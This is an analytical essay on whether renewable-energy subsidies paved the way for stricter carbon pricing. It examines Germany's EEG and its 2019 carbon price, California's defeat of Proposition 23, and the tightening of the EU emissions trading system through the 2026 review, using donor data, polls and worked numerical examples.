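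Pahle and colleagues describe how the surcharge rose from €35.9 a megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.7 in 2013 after a surge of solar installations. For a household that used 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year, the annual charge went up from about €126 to €184. The increase drew much public criticism, and in 2014 the government replaced the fixed tariff for larger installations with a sliding premium, which auctions began to set in 2017. Hoppmann and colleagues (2014), in *Compulsive Policy Making*, found that policymakers had repeatedly changed the solar tariff to deal with particular problems as they arose.

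Under a sliding premium, the operator sells power on the market and receives a top-up to a value set at auction. If that value is €70 a megawatt-hour and the market price is €40, the premium is €30. If the market price is €60, the premium is €10 and the operator still receives €70. The operator earns more only when the market price rises above €70. A carbon price that raises the electricity price from €40 to €60 therefore does not increase this operator's revenue, although it saves whoever pays the premium €20 a megawatt-hour.

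Large industrial consumers could get relief from the surcharge through a hardship clause. Only 40 firms had managed to use it by the end of 2003, but by 2016 more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of Germany's electricity, were at least partly exempt. Pahle and colleagues report a widespread view that these exemptions kept the EEG going by placating energy-intensive industries. If so, the renewable energy lobby did not defeat its strongest opponents, and households and small firms paid to placate them. In 2022 the government ended the surcharge and moved the cost to the federal budget.

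Despite this expense, Germany kept raising its targets for renewable electricity. In the early 2000s the target was 20 percent of consumption by 2020. The government later raised it to 30 percent, then added a target of at least 80 percent by 2050, and by 2026 the aim was 80 percent by 2030. Both effects of subsidies probably contributed to this ratcheting up. The coalition remained a strong political force, and the support that solar power needed fell from around €500 a megawatt-hour in 2000 to about €70 for large plants by 2017. Pahle and colleagues think the fall in costs was very likely essential to the more ambitious targets. (Their paper prints the 2017 figure as €7, evidently an error, since new rooftop systems were still receiving about €80 in 2026.) Much of the fall came from the global market, including the Chinese factories that put many German solar manufacturers out of business.

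But a higher renewables target also brings more business to the subsidised firms. The argument for sequencing requires that these firms helped pass a law that restricts emissions.

### Who wanted the carbon price?

In September 2019 the German government agreed to put a price on carbon dioxide from heating and transport fuels. Praetorius (2019), in *Mögliche CO2-Bepreisungsmodelle*, told a parliamentary panel that the price would start at €10 a tonne and rise in steps. The scheme excluded electricity because the European Union's emissions trading system already covered power plants.

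The renewable energy associations lobbied early for a carbon price, not only for their tariffs. In November 2018 Simone Peter, then president of the federation of renewable energy associations (BEE), wrote in *CO2-Bepreisung im Strom- und Wärmesektor* that a carbon price in all energy sectors was overdue (Peter 2018). *Ein neuer Aufbruch für die Energiewende* (BEE 2019), the federation's July 2019 demands to the ministers preparing the climate package, put the carbon price first, ahead of the expansion of renewable power, and argued that Germany should introduce a national price without waiting for a European one. That October the BEE also submitted detailed comments on the draft of a general climate law, in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundes-Klimaschutzgesetz (KSG)* (2019).

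However, the BEE wanted the carbon price in addition to support for renewable power, and had not offered to trade one for the other. This is compatible with the anecdotal reports that the German coalition resisted replacing subsidies with carbon pricing.

The design of the carbon price also fits the theory poorly. The feed-in tariff had created owners of wind turbines and solar panels, who sell electricity. Most of them had a guaranteed income, and a price on heating oil and petrol did little for them directly. The firms with the most to gain were those selling renewable heat, which compete with oil and gas boilers and had no feed-in tariff. The BEE (2025) made their case in a position paper, arguing that fossil fuels are usually cheaper than renewable ones unless the carbon price is high enough. In 2018, Peter had asked for a carbon tax on electricity, where the tariff had built the industry,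 but the government left it out.

Many others also wanted a carbon price. In March 2019, Caspar, of the environmental group Germanwatch, listed companies and business groups that supported one. EnBW, a large utility, wanted a minimum price of €25 a tonne in the energy sector from 2020 and a carbon price for heating and transport. Vattenfall wanted a national carbon tax and a lower electricity tax. In *Pressegespräch CO2-Bepreisung* (2019), the utilities' association BDEW proposed a scheme much like the one the government chose. BDEW's scheme would have extended the European price, then about €26 a tonne, to heating and transport and returned all the revenue to the public, partly through a cut in the electricity tax. FÖS (2019), a think tank that promotes environmental taxes, compared the main proposals in August 2019. The BEE's was one of several, and some of the others dated from 2017.

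The retailers' association on Caspar's list wanted a carbon price to replace the EEG surcharge, among other things. Its members use a lot of electricity and had paid for the tariff for years. The subsidy did create support for carbon pricing, but among the people who paid for it. Sequencing theory doesn't usually rely on this kind of policy feedback, which suggests that an expensive subsidy may sometimes help a carbon price by making it look like the better deal.

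The climate protests are a rival explanation for the national carbon price. School strikes had been going on since the previous winter, and more than a million people demonstrated across the country on the day the coalition agreed on its climate package, according to BUND Naturschutz's *Klimapaket verfehlt Pariser Klimaschutzziele* (2019). That demonstration came too late to put the carbon price on the agenda. DNR's *Verbändeappell* (2019), a joint appeal by a group of associations, shows that ministers were already preparing it in August. But the earlier months of strikes help to explain why a government that had managed without a national carbon price for decades suddenly wanted one. The size of the renewable energy industry had changed little in those months, so it cannot explain the timing, although it may have made the policy easier to accept.

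The courts are a less plausible cause of the carbon price, which was already in force when the Federal Constitutional Court issued its climate ruling in 2021. The court found that the 2019 climate law left too much of the emissions reduction until after 2030, and the government soon set stricter targets. The ruling is a better explanation for those targets than any lobby is.

The first carbon price was not strict either. The bne, an association of newer energy companies, welcomed it in principle but argued that for the next five years it would be too low to encourage any investment in climate protection (bne 2019). The starting price rose to €25 before the scheme began in 2021, after negotiations with the federal states, many of which had Greens in government. Clean-energy firms had wanted a higher price, but the Greens could insist on one because they had votes in the upper chamber.

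The evidence on the coal phase-out, under which Germany is to stop burning coal for electricity by 2038, is even weaker. In its 2019 paper, the BEE treated the phase-out rules as already on their way and proposed the carbon price to supplement them. That is consistent with support for the phase-out, but it doesn't indicate that the BEE helped bring it about.

The German carbon price is at best a partial case of sequencing under the three conditions that Pahle and colleagues set. There was a barrier, and a stricter policy followed. But the case lacks evidence that the tariff's beneficiaries were decisive, since utilities, retailers and a mass protest movement were asking for much the same thing. The interest-group effect is far easier to see in the history of the tariff itself.

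### The reform of 2026

The European Commission's state-aid approval for the EEG expires at the end of 2026, so Germany had to revise the law. In July the cabinet approved a bill by Katherina Reiche, the conservative economics minister, that would end the fixed tariff for new small rooftop systems. Hansen (2026), in *Regierung beschließt Umbau der Ökostrom-Förderung*, quotes her as saying that the EEG would no longer be an all-inclusive, worry-free package. Owners of new small systems would have to sell their power on the market and would receive a temporary payment to ease the change.

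According to the Bundestag's *Experten* (2026), the bill would have cut that payment from a tariff of about 8 cents a kilowatt-hour for 20 years to 5.2 cents for three years. A household that feeds in 4,000 kilowatt-hours a year would be guaranteed €624 in total, down from about €6,400. Systems of 100 kilowatts or more would move to contracts for difference, which protect the operator when market prices are low but take back part of the extra revenue when they are high. Under these contracts, operators would gain even less from a carbon price than they do under a sliding premium.

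The solar association called the bill a massive brake on investment, and the BEE complained that wind and solar owners would bear the cost of delays in building the grid. The far-right AfD introduced a bill to abolish the EEG. Falling solar prices had given the industry a new argument, that the subsidy was now too small to be worth abolishing. In the last weeks of negotiation, the solar association cited research that a typical new system on a family home needs only 0.8 cents of support per kilowatt-hour, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Solar lobby, industry and NGOs make last push to shape Germany’s renewables* (2026). The BDI, which had fought the Act of 2000, pressed the government to keep to its plan to cut costs.

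Small owners won five more years of the fixed tariff for new systems of up to 20 kilowatts when the conservatives and Social Democrats reached a deal on 30 November, according to Hansen (2026) in *Koalition einigt sich auf EEG und Netzpaket*. Anyone who installs one in that time will receive a set rate for 20 years. Reiche had also wanted to stop compensating new wind and solar plants in congested areas when the grid cannot take their power. The parties dropped this and will instead limit how much such plants may feed in. Citizens' energy projects get a preferential segment in the auctions, according to Bröer (2026) in *Koalition einigt sich bei EEG-Novelle und Netzpaket*.

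As in 1997, the economics ministry proposed a cut and members of parliament refused it, but this time the refusal was the position of a governing party. The Social Democrats negotiated for the tariff, and their environment minister argued that Germany needed to become independent of oil and gas faster because the war in Iran had driven up oil prices. High energy prices reduce the lobby's effect in Aklin and Urpelainen's model, so the lobby may have contributed less to this outcome than it did in 1997.

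The BEE welcomed the deal as "just in time", according to ZDFheute's *Koalition bei Ökostrom-Förderung und Netzpaket einig*. At the end of November, the parties had not yet named a date for the parliamentary vote, and the Commission had not yet approved the new rules. Without its approval, new installations could go without support from January 2027.

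## California's climate law and the defeat of Proposition 23

In November 2010 Californians voted on Proposition 23, which would have suspended the state's climate law, AB 32. Clean-technology investors helped pay for the campaign to keep the law, and 61.5 percent of voters chose to keep it. The German renewable energy industry had mostly defended payments to its own members, whereas these investors defended a law that mainly burdened refineries, power stations and factories. The Californian campaign is therefore closer to what advocates of policy sequencing hope for, although the investors may not have been the reason the law survived.

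### Three decades of earlier policy

*Cultivating a Green Political Landscape* (Biber 2013) is the fullest account of the campaign. It argues that by the time of the vote, California's earlier energy policies had changed what its businesses wanted. Eric Biber also co-wrote the "winning coalitions" article.

California took early steps on air quality in the 1960s, and in 1974 it became the first American state to set efficiency standards for appliances. In the late 1970s and early 1980s it offered tax credits and other subsidies for renewable power. After a lull of about ten years, it passed two important laws in 2002. One required utilities to get 20 percent of their electricity from renewable sources by 2017, and the other limited carbon emissions from new cars.

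The state also changed how utilities earn money. Suppose a utility needs $500 million a year for its fixed costs and expects to sell 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it adds 5 cents to the price of each. If its customers use a tenth less electricity, it loses $50 million. A regulator can let the utility recover that money through later rates. California's regulators supported conservation for decades, and the big utilities invested more in saving energy than in new power plants.

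Between 1975 and 2005 California's renewable power output grew about sixfold. Electricity use per person stayed roughly level in the state but rose by half in the United States as a whole. From 2006 to 2010 California received 40 to 50 percent of all American venture capital for clean technology. Estimates of clean-technology jobs around 2010 range from 30,000 to 174,000, depending on which jobs the researchers counted.

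State policy probably caused some of this growth. Biber cites a survey of 41 clean-technology investors in which 65 percent said state renewable quotas had been important or critical to their decisions. But California attracts a large share of American venture capital in every field, so some of the money would have come anyway. Biber acknowledges that direct causation is hard to prove.

AB 32 followed in 2006 and required California to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2020. It gave the state's Air Resources Board broad powers to decide how. The board's programme included a 10 percent cut in the carbon content of transport fuels. It also included an emissions trading system, usually called cap-and-trade in the United States, in case other measures fell short. The Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, championed the law, and Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), one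 of the state's largest utilities, supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, Chevron and the regional oil association opposed it.

### What Proposition 23 would have done

Proposition 23 would have suspended AB 32 until California's unemployment rate was 5.5 percent or less for four consecutive quarters. According to the text in Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 23, Suspension of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reduction Law Initiative (2010)*, the measure would have voided regulations already adopted under AB 32 during the suspension and barred state agencies from proposing new ones. Unemployment was 4.8 percent when Schwarzenegger signed AB 32 and about 12 percent at the time of the vote. California had met the condition only three times since 1976, so Biber treats the suspension as a repeal in practice.

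Much of California's climate policy would have survived even if Proposition 23 had passed. UCLA School of Law listed measures that would probably have continued, and these accounted for 49 percent of the planned emission cuts. They included the car standards, most efficiency programmes and the existing quota for renewable electricity. A solar developer that sold power to a utility under that quota would have kept its customer, but Proposition 23 would have blocked a planned increase in the quota.

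Both sides campaigned mainly on jobs. Supporters said the suspension would save more than a million jobs, while opponents said it would destroy hundreds of thousands in clean energy. The state estimated in the California Secretary of State's *Official Voter Information Guide* that the suspension would probably bring a modest net increase in economic activity.

### Who paid for the campaign

Supporters of Proposition 23 raised about $10.5 million, 93 percent of it from oil companies. State filings collected in Ballotpedia's *Donations to California's 2010 ballot propositions* show that two Texas oil refiners, Valero and Tesoro, gave $5.1 million and $2.0 million. A subsidiary of Koch Industries, a Kansas conglomerate, gave another $1 million. The Adam Smith Foundation of Missouri gave $498,000, although it had raised barely $5,000 in 2009, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oil industry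 is driving force behind Proposition 23’s attack*.

Valero and Tesoro had more to fear from AB 32 than most oil companies did. They produced no crude oil, so they relied on thin refining margins. They had also invested in refineries for heavy, high-sulphur oil, which takes more energy to process. The fuel standard planned under AB 32 would have penalised them for that.

Opponents of Proposition 23 raised about $31 million, nearly three times as much as supporters. (Ballotpedia puts the total for both sides at $49.8 million, probably because it counts money twice when one committee passed it to another.) Biber estimates that people and companies with a clear connection to clean technology gave at least 30 percent of the opponents' money. The estimate is conservative because many donors did not state an affiliation.

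Some of the larger donors in Ballotpedia's lists were:

| Donors against Proposition 23 | Amount | Share of $31 million |
|---|---|---|
| Six large environmental groups | $9.7 million | 31% |
| Thomas Steyer, investor | $5.0 million | 16% |
| John and Ann Doerr and Vinod Khosla, venture capital | $3.1 million | 10% |
| PG&E | $0.5 million | 2% |
| SunRun, solar installer | $0.2 million | under 1% |

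Steyer, the Doerrs and Khosla together gave $8.2 million, so three households gave most of the clean-technology money that Biber could identify. Steyer's classification as a clean-technology donor is also doubtful. Biber relies on press reports that Steyer was heavily involved in clean-technology investment, but Steyer was co-managing partner of Farallon Capital Management, according to MapLight's *Thomas Steyer Gives $1 Million to Oppose Prop. 26* (2010). Farallon is a hedge fund with investments in many industries. Without his donations, the clean-technology share falls to about 14 percent.

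The companies that made or installed clean-energy equipment gave little. SunRun is the only renewable energy company on Ballotpedia's list of donors of $100,000 or more. The state's wind and solar associations opposed Proposition 23 but are not on the list. Biber finds it "somewhat mysterious" that the industry did not do more. One of his explanations is that the policies that helped it most, such as the renewable quota, were not directly at stake. If so, California's solar companies were like the German household on a fixed tariff, which has no direct reason to care about a carbon price.

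### Did the investors decide the result?

Even without the $8.2 million from the three investor households, opponents would have had about $23 million, more than twice as much as supporters. Environmental groups gave more than these investors, and many of the other large donors were rich individuals with no obvious stake in clean energy, such as Bill Gates and the film director James Cameron.

Proposition 23 also lost by a wide margin. About 5.97 million people voted against it and 3.73 million voted for it, so about 1.1 million voters would have had to switch sides to change the outcome.

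Polls suggest that the investors' money had some effect, but not much. A *Los Angeles Times* poll in September 2010 found 40 percent for the measure and 38 percent against. The newspaper's late October poll found 37 percent for and 48 percent against. Most donations from clean-technology investors arrived between the two polls, which is consistent with their advertisements changing voters' minds. But the Field Poll, a separate Californian survey, had already found 48 percent against and 36 percent for in early summer, before that money came in. Undecided voters supplied most of the final margin. Support on election day was barely higher than in the October poll, while opposition had grown by more than 13 points. Voters who know little about a ballot measure tend to reject it, so some of that increase would have come without any advertising.

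Party loyalty mattered more than any economic variable in Biber's analysis of county results. Support for Proposition 23 was lower in counties where the Democratic candidate for governor did better. But Democratic votes alone cannot explain the size of the defeat. In Placer County, 48 percent of registered voters were Republicans and 29 percent were Democrats, yet 52 percent of those who voted on the measure rejected it.

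Californians do not always vote for environmental measures. On the day they defeated Proposition 23, they also rejected an $18 vehicle charge to pay for state parks. In 2006, the year AB 32 became law, they rejected a tax on oil extraction that would have funded renewable energy research. The "no" side won all three votes, so the results could simply reflect a preference for keeping existing law. Biber replies that Proposition 23 did unusually badly even for a ballot measure. Its share of the vote was almost a standard deviation below the average for 126 measures since 2000. That is a heavy defeat but not an extraordinary one, since roughly one measure in five would do worse if vote shares were normally distributed.

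#### "Texas oil companies"

The opponents' most effective message may have been about who was funding Proposition 23. More than 70 percent of the money for the measure came from outside California, and the official argument against it began by blaming "Texas oil companies". The opponents' polling found that this message worked well with undecided voters. Voters who know little about a measure often judge it by its backers, and the two out-of-state refiners behind Proposition 23 were easy to attack.

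California's own businesses could have made that message less convincing by supporting Proposition 23, but few did. The Chamber of Commerce took no position, though it had led the opposition to AB 32 in 2006. Chevron, which then had its headquarters and many of its refineries in the state, stayed neutral. The three largest electric utilities opposed the measure. Biber thinks the earlier policies mattered most in shaping these positions, because firms that had already paid to adapt had less reason to fight the law. PG&E had invested heavily in renewable and other low-carbon power, and Chevron had spent money making its Californian operations more efficient.

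The California case is closer to Kelsey's account of the CFC producers than to the usual account of subsidies. Rules and quotas gave some established companies a reason to stop resisting, while the new companies supplied only a small part of the campaign's money. But Biber offers other explanations for Chevron's silence that don't require any change in its interests. The company may have thought that Proposition 23 would lose, or feared that angry politicians would respond with a tax on oil extraction.

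#### An industry as an argument

The clean-technology industry also gave opponents of Proposition 23 an argument about jobs. Their polling found that 65 percent of voters thought clean technology was, and would remain, an important source of jobs in California. The campaign deliberately avoided climate change because that argument mattered only to people who were already firmly against the proposition. One explanation for the result, reported by Roosevelt (2010), was that Californians saw the climate law as the way to a new economy based on clean energy. Without a clean-energy industry, opponents would have struggled to make their case in a state with 12 percent unemployment.

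The argument did not persuade everyone. The secretary-treasurer of the State Building and Construction Trades Council supported Proposition 23, saying that green jobs should not put existing blue-collar jobs at risk, while the carpenters, sheet metal workers and Teamsters opposed it. Rich investors were also an easy target, though less so than Texas oil companies. An opinion article quoted in IVN's *Proposition 23 draws fire for controversial ties to oil and Tea Party* (2010) warned that AB 32 would enrich Silicon Valley's "billionaire hedge fund managers and venture capitalists" at everyone else's expense.

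Biber also looked for signs that local economic interests had shaped the vote. Counties that produced more renewable energy were no more likely to reject Proposition 23, although this measure leaves out equipment makers and research companies. Counties with high carbon emissions per person were no more likely to support it, whereas members of Congress from high-carbon districts had been less likely to vote for the national climate bill the year before. Biber suggests that Californians did not see AB 32 as a threat to their local economy because so few local businesses told them it was. But county averages can hide how individuals vote, so the county results are only suggestive.

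### Proposition 26 passed the same day

Oil companies did better with another measure on the same ballot. Voters approved Proposition 26 by 52.5 to 47.5 percent. It extended the two-thirds vote already required for tax increases to many charges that the legislature had been able to pass as fees with a simple majority. In the 80-seat Assembly, this raised the number of votes needed for a new charge on polluters from 41 to 54.

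Chevron, which had been neutral on Proposition 23, gave $3.75 million to the campaign for Proposition 26, and the Chamber of Commerce gave $3.4 million. ExxonMobil, Shell and ConocoPhillips also contributed. The same campaign opposed a separate measure on the state budget, so it is impossible to say how much was meant for Proposition 26 alone. But the contributions weaken the idea that California's oil industry had accepted environmental regulation. Proposition 26 concerned a rule about legislative majorities, which sounds duller than suspending a climate law and is harder to present as an attack on clean air.

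The clean-technology investors noticed Proposition 26 late. MapLight (2010) reported on 29 October, four days before the vote, that its supporters had raised over $17.7 million and its opponents about $6.5 million. Steyer had given the opposition $1 million that week and Doerr $400,000. Together they had spent about five times as much opposing Proposition 23, where their side was already far ahead.

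Environmentalists thus kept their climate law but lost an easier way to fund later ones. In the illustration from Pahle and colleagues' framework, this would be as if the institutional limit had fallen while the limit set by industrial lobbies had stayed the same.

### Stricter targets after 2010

California later passed stricter targets. In 2011 it raised the renewable quota to 33 percent by 2020, with votes from about a fifth of Republican legislators, and in 2015 it raised it to 50 percent by 2030. SB 32, passed in 2016, required the state to cut emissions to 40 percent below their 1990 level by 2030.

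Earlier policy probably helped, both by lowering the cost of clean energy and by expanding green industries. According to Pahle and colleagues, by 2015 the typical American price of large solar installations had fallen by almost 60 percent from its 2007–2009 level, and the cost of wind projects had fallen by about 27 percent from its peak. They attribute these declines partly to California's quota and partly to global markets. They also argue that figures on jobs and business in green industries helped build support for the 2030 emissions targets.

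The clean-energy companies gave renewable energy policy priority over limits on carbon. Pahle and colleagues write that the coalition that had grown up around renewable energy and the utilities "actively supported" renewable energy policy and, "less directly", limits on carbon. A higher renewable energy quota guarantees customers for a wind developer, whereas a lower emissions cap helps only if it raises the price of competing power or makes utilities buy more wind power. SB 32 also depended on other groups. Environmental justice organisations, which represent people living near refineries and other polluters, had opposed cap-and-trade from the start because it might leave their neighbourhoods as polluted as before. The legislature passed SB 32 with a companion law directing state agencies to address these organisations' concerns.

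#### The price of two thirds

Cap-and-trade needed a new mandate for the years after 2020. A simple majority might have been enough to extend it, but opponents could then have challenged the sale of allowances in court under Proposition 26. Governor Jerry Brown therefore sought a two-thirds vote in each chamber in 2017, which required votes from moderate Democrats and some Republicans.

The resulting law, AB 398, extended the system to 2030 and made several concessions to oil companies and other large emitters. It stopped local air districts from setting their own carbon dioxide limits for plants covered by the system, and it continued to give industry a generous supply of free allowances. Free allowances lower a refinery's costs but still leave it a financial reason to cut emissions. At a price of $20 per tonne, a refinery that emits 2 million tonnes and gets 90 percent of its allowances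 free pays $4 million instead of $40 million, and it still saves $20 for each tonne it cuts.

Brown would not have needed to offer the oil industry so much if clean-energy companies could have secured the votes of two thirds of the legislature. The extension preserved the carbon price, but its terms suggest that the oil industry still had a great deal of power seven years after Texan oil companies lost the vote on Proposition 23. Many environmental justice groups opposed the deal for that reason.

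In September 2025 the legislature extended the system again, to 2045, and renamed it "cap-and-invest". The wider package of energy laws also made it easier to drill for oil in Kern County, the centre of the state's oil industry. Valero had announced plans to close its refinery at Benicia, near San Francisco, and politicians were worried about petrol prices. Voters had declined to suspend AB 32 in 2010 despite the threat of higher fuel costs, but the prospect of losing refineries helped persuade a Democratic legislature to support more drilling.

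The 2025 extension left the detailed rules to the Air Resources Board, which began working on them in 2026. The number of allowances the board issues will determine how strict the system is, and the number it gives away will determine how much of the cost refineries bear.

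## European renewables policy and the tightening of emissions trading

The European Union set its first target for renewable electricity in 2001 and opened its emissions trading system (ETS) in 2005. Germany and some other members were already subsidising wind and solar power, so subsidies came before carbon pricing, as in the theory that Meckling and colleagues apply to Europe. The ETS has since become much stricter. Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle examined whether renewable energy policy helped to tighten it in *Starting low, reaching high?* (2020). They found that cheaper renewables helped, but the renewable energy industry and the supporters of emissions trading were rivals for most of the period.

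### Too many allowances

The ETS covers about 40 percent of EU emissions, mainly from power stations and heavy industry, according to Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026). At first each government set its own national cap and divided the allowances among its own companies, subject to review by the European Commission. The law required governments to give away almost all the allowances for free. A government that was strict with its steelmakers put them at a disadvantage against steelmakers in other member states, so governments tended to be generous. Companies received more allowances than they needed, and by late 2007 allowances from the pilot period were nearly worthless.

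The financial crisis produced another glut of allowances. Factories made less and so emitted less, and companies could also use cheap credits from projects abroad in place of allowances. The Commission counted a surplus of about 2 billion allowances, roughly what the system used in a year. In 2013 the price fell below €5 a tonne, a level that adds about half a cent to the cost of a kilowatt-hour of coal power.

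### Tightening the cap

A 2009 law replaced the national caps with a single EU-wide cap from 2013. It also made auctions the normal way for power companies to get allowances, while industry kept many free ones.

The cap falls each year by a percentage of a fixed starting quantity, so it drops by the same number of allowances every year until lawmakers change the rate. The table shows how many allowances each rate would remove per year if the starting quantity were 2,000 million. Leipprand and colleagues give the rates up to 2.2 percent, and Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026) gives the later ones.

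| Years | Annual cut | Allowances removed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2020 | 1.74% | 34.8 million |
| 2021–2023 | 2.2% | 44 million |
| 2024–2027 | 4.3% | 86 million |
| 2028–2030 | 4.4% | 88 million |
| 2031–2035 (proposed) | 3.7% | 74 million |
| 2036–2040 (proposed) | 1.7% | 34 million |

At 1.74 percent a year, the cap would take 57 years to reach zero. At 4.4 percent it would take less than 23.

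Companies already held 2 billion allowances, which a falling cap did not remove. The EU first postponed the auction of 900 million allowances, and in 2019 it started the market stability reserve. The reserve withholds some allowances from auction when more than 833 million are in circulation and releases some when fewer than 400 million are. The original law set the annual intake at 12 percent of the allowances in circulation, but the 2018 reform doubled it to 24 percent before the reserve started operating. With 2 billion allowances in circulation, the reserve would take in 480 million in a year instead of 240 million.

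The 2018 reform also provided for permanently cancelling allowances in the reserve above a certain number. The EU has cancelled more than 3 billion allowances since 2023, according to Adnkronos' *Ets, l’Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*.

Allowance prices rose to between €20 and €30 after the 2018 reform. They reached €88.86 at the end of October 2026, according to nettg.pl's *Ceny uprawnień do emisji CO2 wzrosły w październiku o 5 proc*. At that price, carbon adds almost 9 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour of coal power. Expensive natural gas, as well as policy, contributed to the recent rise, because it made coal more competitive and so increased demand for allowances.

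### The renewable energy directives

The EU's 2001 renewable energy directive set a non-binding target of 22 percent of electricity from renewable sources by 2010. The 2009 directive also covered heating and transport. It required 20 percent of all energy to come from renewable sources by 2020 and gave each country its own binding target. The 2018 directive set an EU target of 32 percent by 2030 but dropped the binding national targets. In 2023 the EU raised the 2030 target to 42.5 percent.

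The directives set renewable energy targets for governments and left them to pay for the energy with their own tariffs and other subsidies. Governments twice rejected the Commission's proposals for an EU-wide market in renewable energy certificates. Those with well-developed subsidies wanted to protect their own rules and manufacturers.

### Subsidised wind under a fixed cap

Renewables subsidies and emissions trading interfere with each other. The trading scheme's cap fixes total emissions, so a subsidised wind farm that replaces a coal plant frees up allowances that another company can buy and use. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because emissions pushed down in one place come up in another.

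A small model shows how it works. Let *E* be what companies would emit without a carbon price, *R* the emissions that subsidised renewables avoid and *C* the cap, all in millions of tonnes. The companies have to make the remaining cuts themselves, starting with the cheapest. If each further million tonnes raises the cost of the last cut by *m* euros, the allowance price is

*p* = *m*(*E* − *R* − *C*)

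Suppose companies would emit 130 million tonnes without a carbon price.

| Situation | *R* | *C* | *m* | Price | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidies | 0 | 100 | €2 | €60 | 100 |
| Subsidised wind | 10 | 100 | €2 | €40 | 100 |
| Subsidised wind, tighter cap | 10 | 90 | €2 | €60 | 90 |
| No subsidies, looser cap | 0 | 110 | €2 | €40 | 110 |
| Cheaper technology, no subsidies | 0 | 100 | €1 | €30 | 100 |

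Subsidised wind power lowers the price from €60 to €40 but leaves emissions at 100 million tonnes. Emissions fall only if lawmakers lower the cap. They can take it down to 90 million tonnes before the price returns to €60, so companies that could live with the old price can live with the tighter cap. This is the cost effect at its most useful, but it depends on lawmakers actually lowering the cap. (If renewables avoided more than 30 million tonnes, the price would fall to zero and emissions would drop below the cap.)

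A low carbon price does not prove that a government's climate policy is cheap, because the government may simply have set a weak cap. The same €40 price can result from a cap of 100 million tonnes with plentiful wind power or a cap of 110 million tonnes with no wind power.

The other way to make wind farms reduce total emissions is to cancel allowances. Suppose companies hold on to the 10 million allowances that the wind farms freed up, and the total in circulation stays well above the reserve's threshold. Within five years, the reserve takes in about 7.5 million of them at an intake rate of 24 percent, but only about 4.7 million at 12 percent. This intake reduces total emissions only if the EU then cancels the allowances.

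Nobody has firmly established how large the waterbed effect has been. It was probably hard to separate in the years of surplus from the effects of the recession and the foreign credits, which also pushed the price down. But the argument was useful to opponents of renewable energy subsidies. Around 2014, Britain and several other countries, backed by industry lobbies, offered to accept a strong carbon target if the EU dropped its renewable energy target.

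### What strengthened each policy

Leipprand and colleagues used process tracing, which means reconstructing a series of decisions in detail to find what caused them. They read official documents and earlier research, then interviewed 19 experts, 11 of them German. Most of the interviewees were officials, so the study mainly describes lobbying from the officials' point of view. The researchers judged a policy stricter if its targets rose, if it covered more emissions or countries, or if its design made the targets more likely to be met.

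The low allowance price helped the ETS politically. It contradicted industry's more alarming predictions about cost and made the system look ineffective, which gave reformers an argument for changing it. Kelsey would not have expected this, since she argues that low carbon prices create no new supporters. But the ETS did gain supporters among the people who ran it, as officials, researchers and company specialists learned how the system worked and wanted it to work better. Some interviewees thought finance ministries had come to support it for the auction revenue, although others thought the sums were too small to matter.

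Free allowances kept industry from trying to destroy the emissions trading system. One interviewee said of industry lobbyists that "all they would ask for in meetings was higher shares of free allocation". The EU made similar deals with governments. It overcame a blocking minority against the market stability reserve by letting Central and Eastern European countries contribute less to it. Leipprand and colleagues think this compensation held off opposition while other processes strengthened the system, but didn't create any support of its own.

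Centralisation mattered because it stopped national governments from competing to give their industries generous allocations. It also prevented a new government in one country from loosening that country's cap. Seven interviewees said that governments did not oppose the EU-wide cap, and one said nobody wanted to continue with national allocation. Ministers were apparently glad to stop haggling with their own industries.

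Renewable energy policy had a stronger lobby but a less steady history. Industry associations influenced the 2009 directive, although its binding national targets also owed a lot to unexpected and short-lived support from Tony Blair's government in Britain. Wind and solar power became much cheaper, but some governments were slow to lower their tariffs. Costs to customers therefore rose steeply, and Spain, Italy, the Czech Republic and Bulgaria cut support sharply. Seven interviewees said this experience made governments less willing to accept stricter EU rules.

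The EU had no way to compensate a country whose subsidies had become too expensive, but some governments could protect their own heavy industry. Germany exempted its heavy industry from most of the surcharge. The Czech Republic offered no such exemption, and its large industrial users lobbied hard against the subsidies.

The EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) had an advantage over renewable energy subsidies that didn't depend on how strong its supporters were. A carbon price that starts low costs little until lawmakers tighten it, whereas subsidies cost more as they bring more renewable energy online, unless governments keep lowering the rate.

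### Who asked for a tighter cap?

The EU had renewable energy subsidies before it created the ETS, but renewable energy associations did not support the new carbon price or lobby for it. They doubted that it would cut emissions and feared that it would replace their subsidies. Seven interviewees described strong rivalry between supporters of the two policies, who generally assumed that whatever helped one would hurt the other.

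Three interviewees said some power companies were pushing more actively for an ambitious ETS by the time of the 2018 reform. These companies had a financial reason to do so, because a utility that sells wind power at market prices earns more when a carbon price makes coal power more expensive. Leipprand and colleagues think renewable subsidies and the ETS together moved these companies toward clean power. This would be an interest-group effect that came more from changing established companies than from creating new ones. PG&E's investments may have changed that company in a similar way in California.

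Renewable energy associations also came to favour a high carbon price, which reduces the subsidy their members need. Leipprand and colleagues cite two documents for this, one of them a 2019 paper by the German federation BEE, written after the 2018 reform became law. Manufacturers exposed to foreign competition remained the strongest opponents.

Leipprand and colleagues conclude that their results do not fully support the idea that green industrial policy prepares the way for carbon pricing. They give more weight to falling costs and to what policymakers learned from earlier mistakes than to an alliance between the two camps. The study was unlikely to be biased against the theory, because they had chosen the EU as a case where sequencing was especially likely to appear, and one of them, Pahle, had led the work on the four barriers.

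Their research ended before the 2023 reform, which nearly doubled the rate at which the cap falls. The reform was part of "Fit for 55", a package named after the EU's target of cutting net emissions by 55 percent by 2030. If the ETS delivers less than its share of such a target, farms, cars and homes must cut more. Two interviewees had already called this a built-in ratchet. Clean-energy companies may have helped win the 55 percent target, but once it was set, much of the tightening would have followed without further lobbying from them.

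### The 2026 review

In July 2026, the Commission proposed tightening the emissions cap more slowly. The annual cut in the cap would drop to 3.7 percent starting in 2031 and to 1.7 percent starting in 2036. Steel, cement and other industries covered by the EU's carbon charge on imports would keep some free allowances until 2038 instead of 2034.

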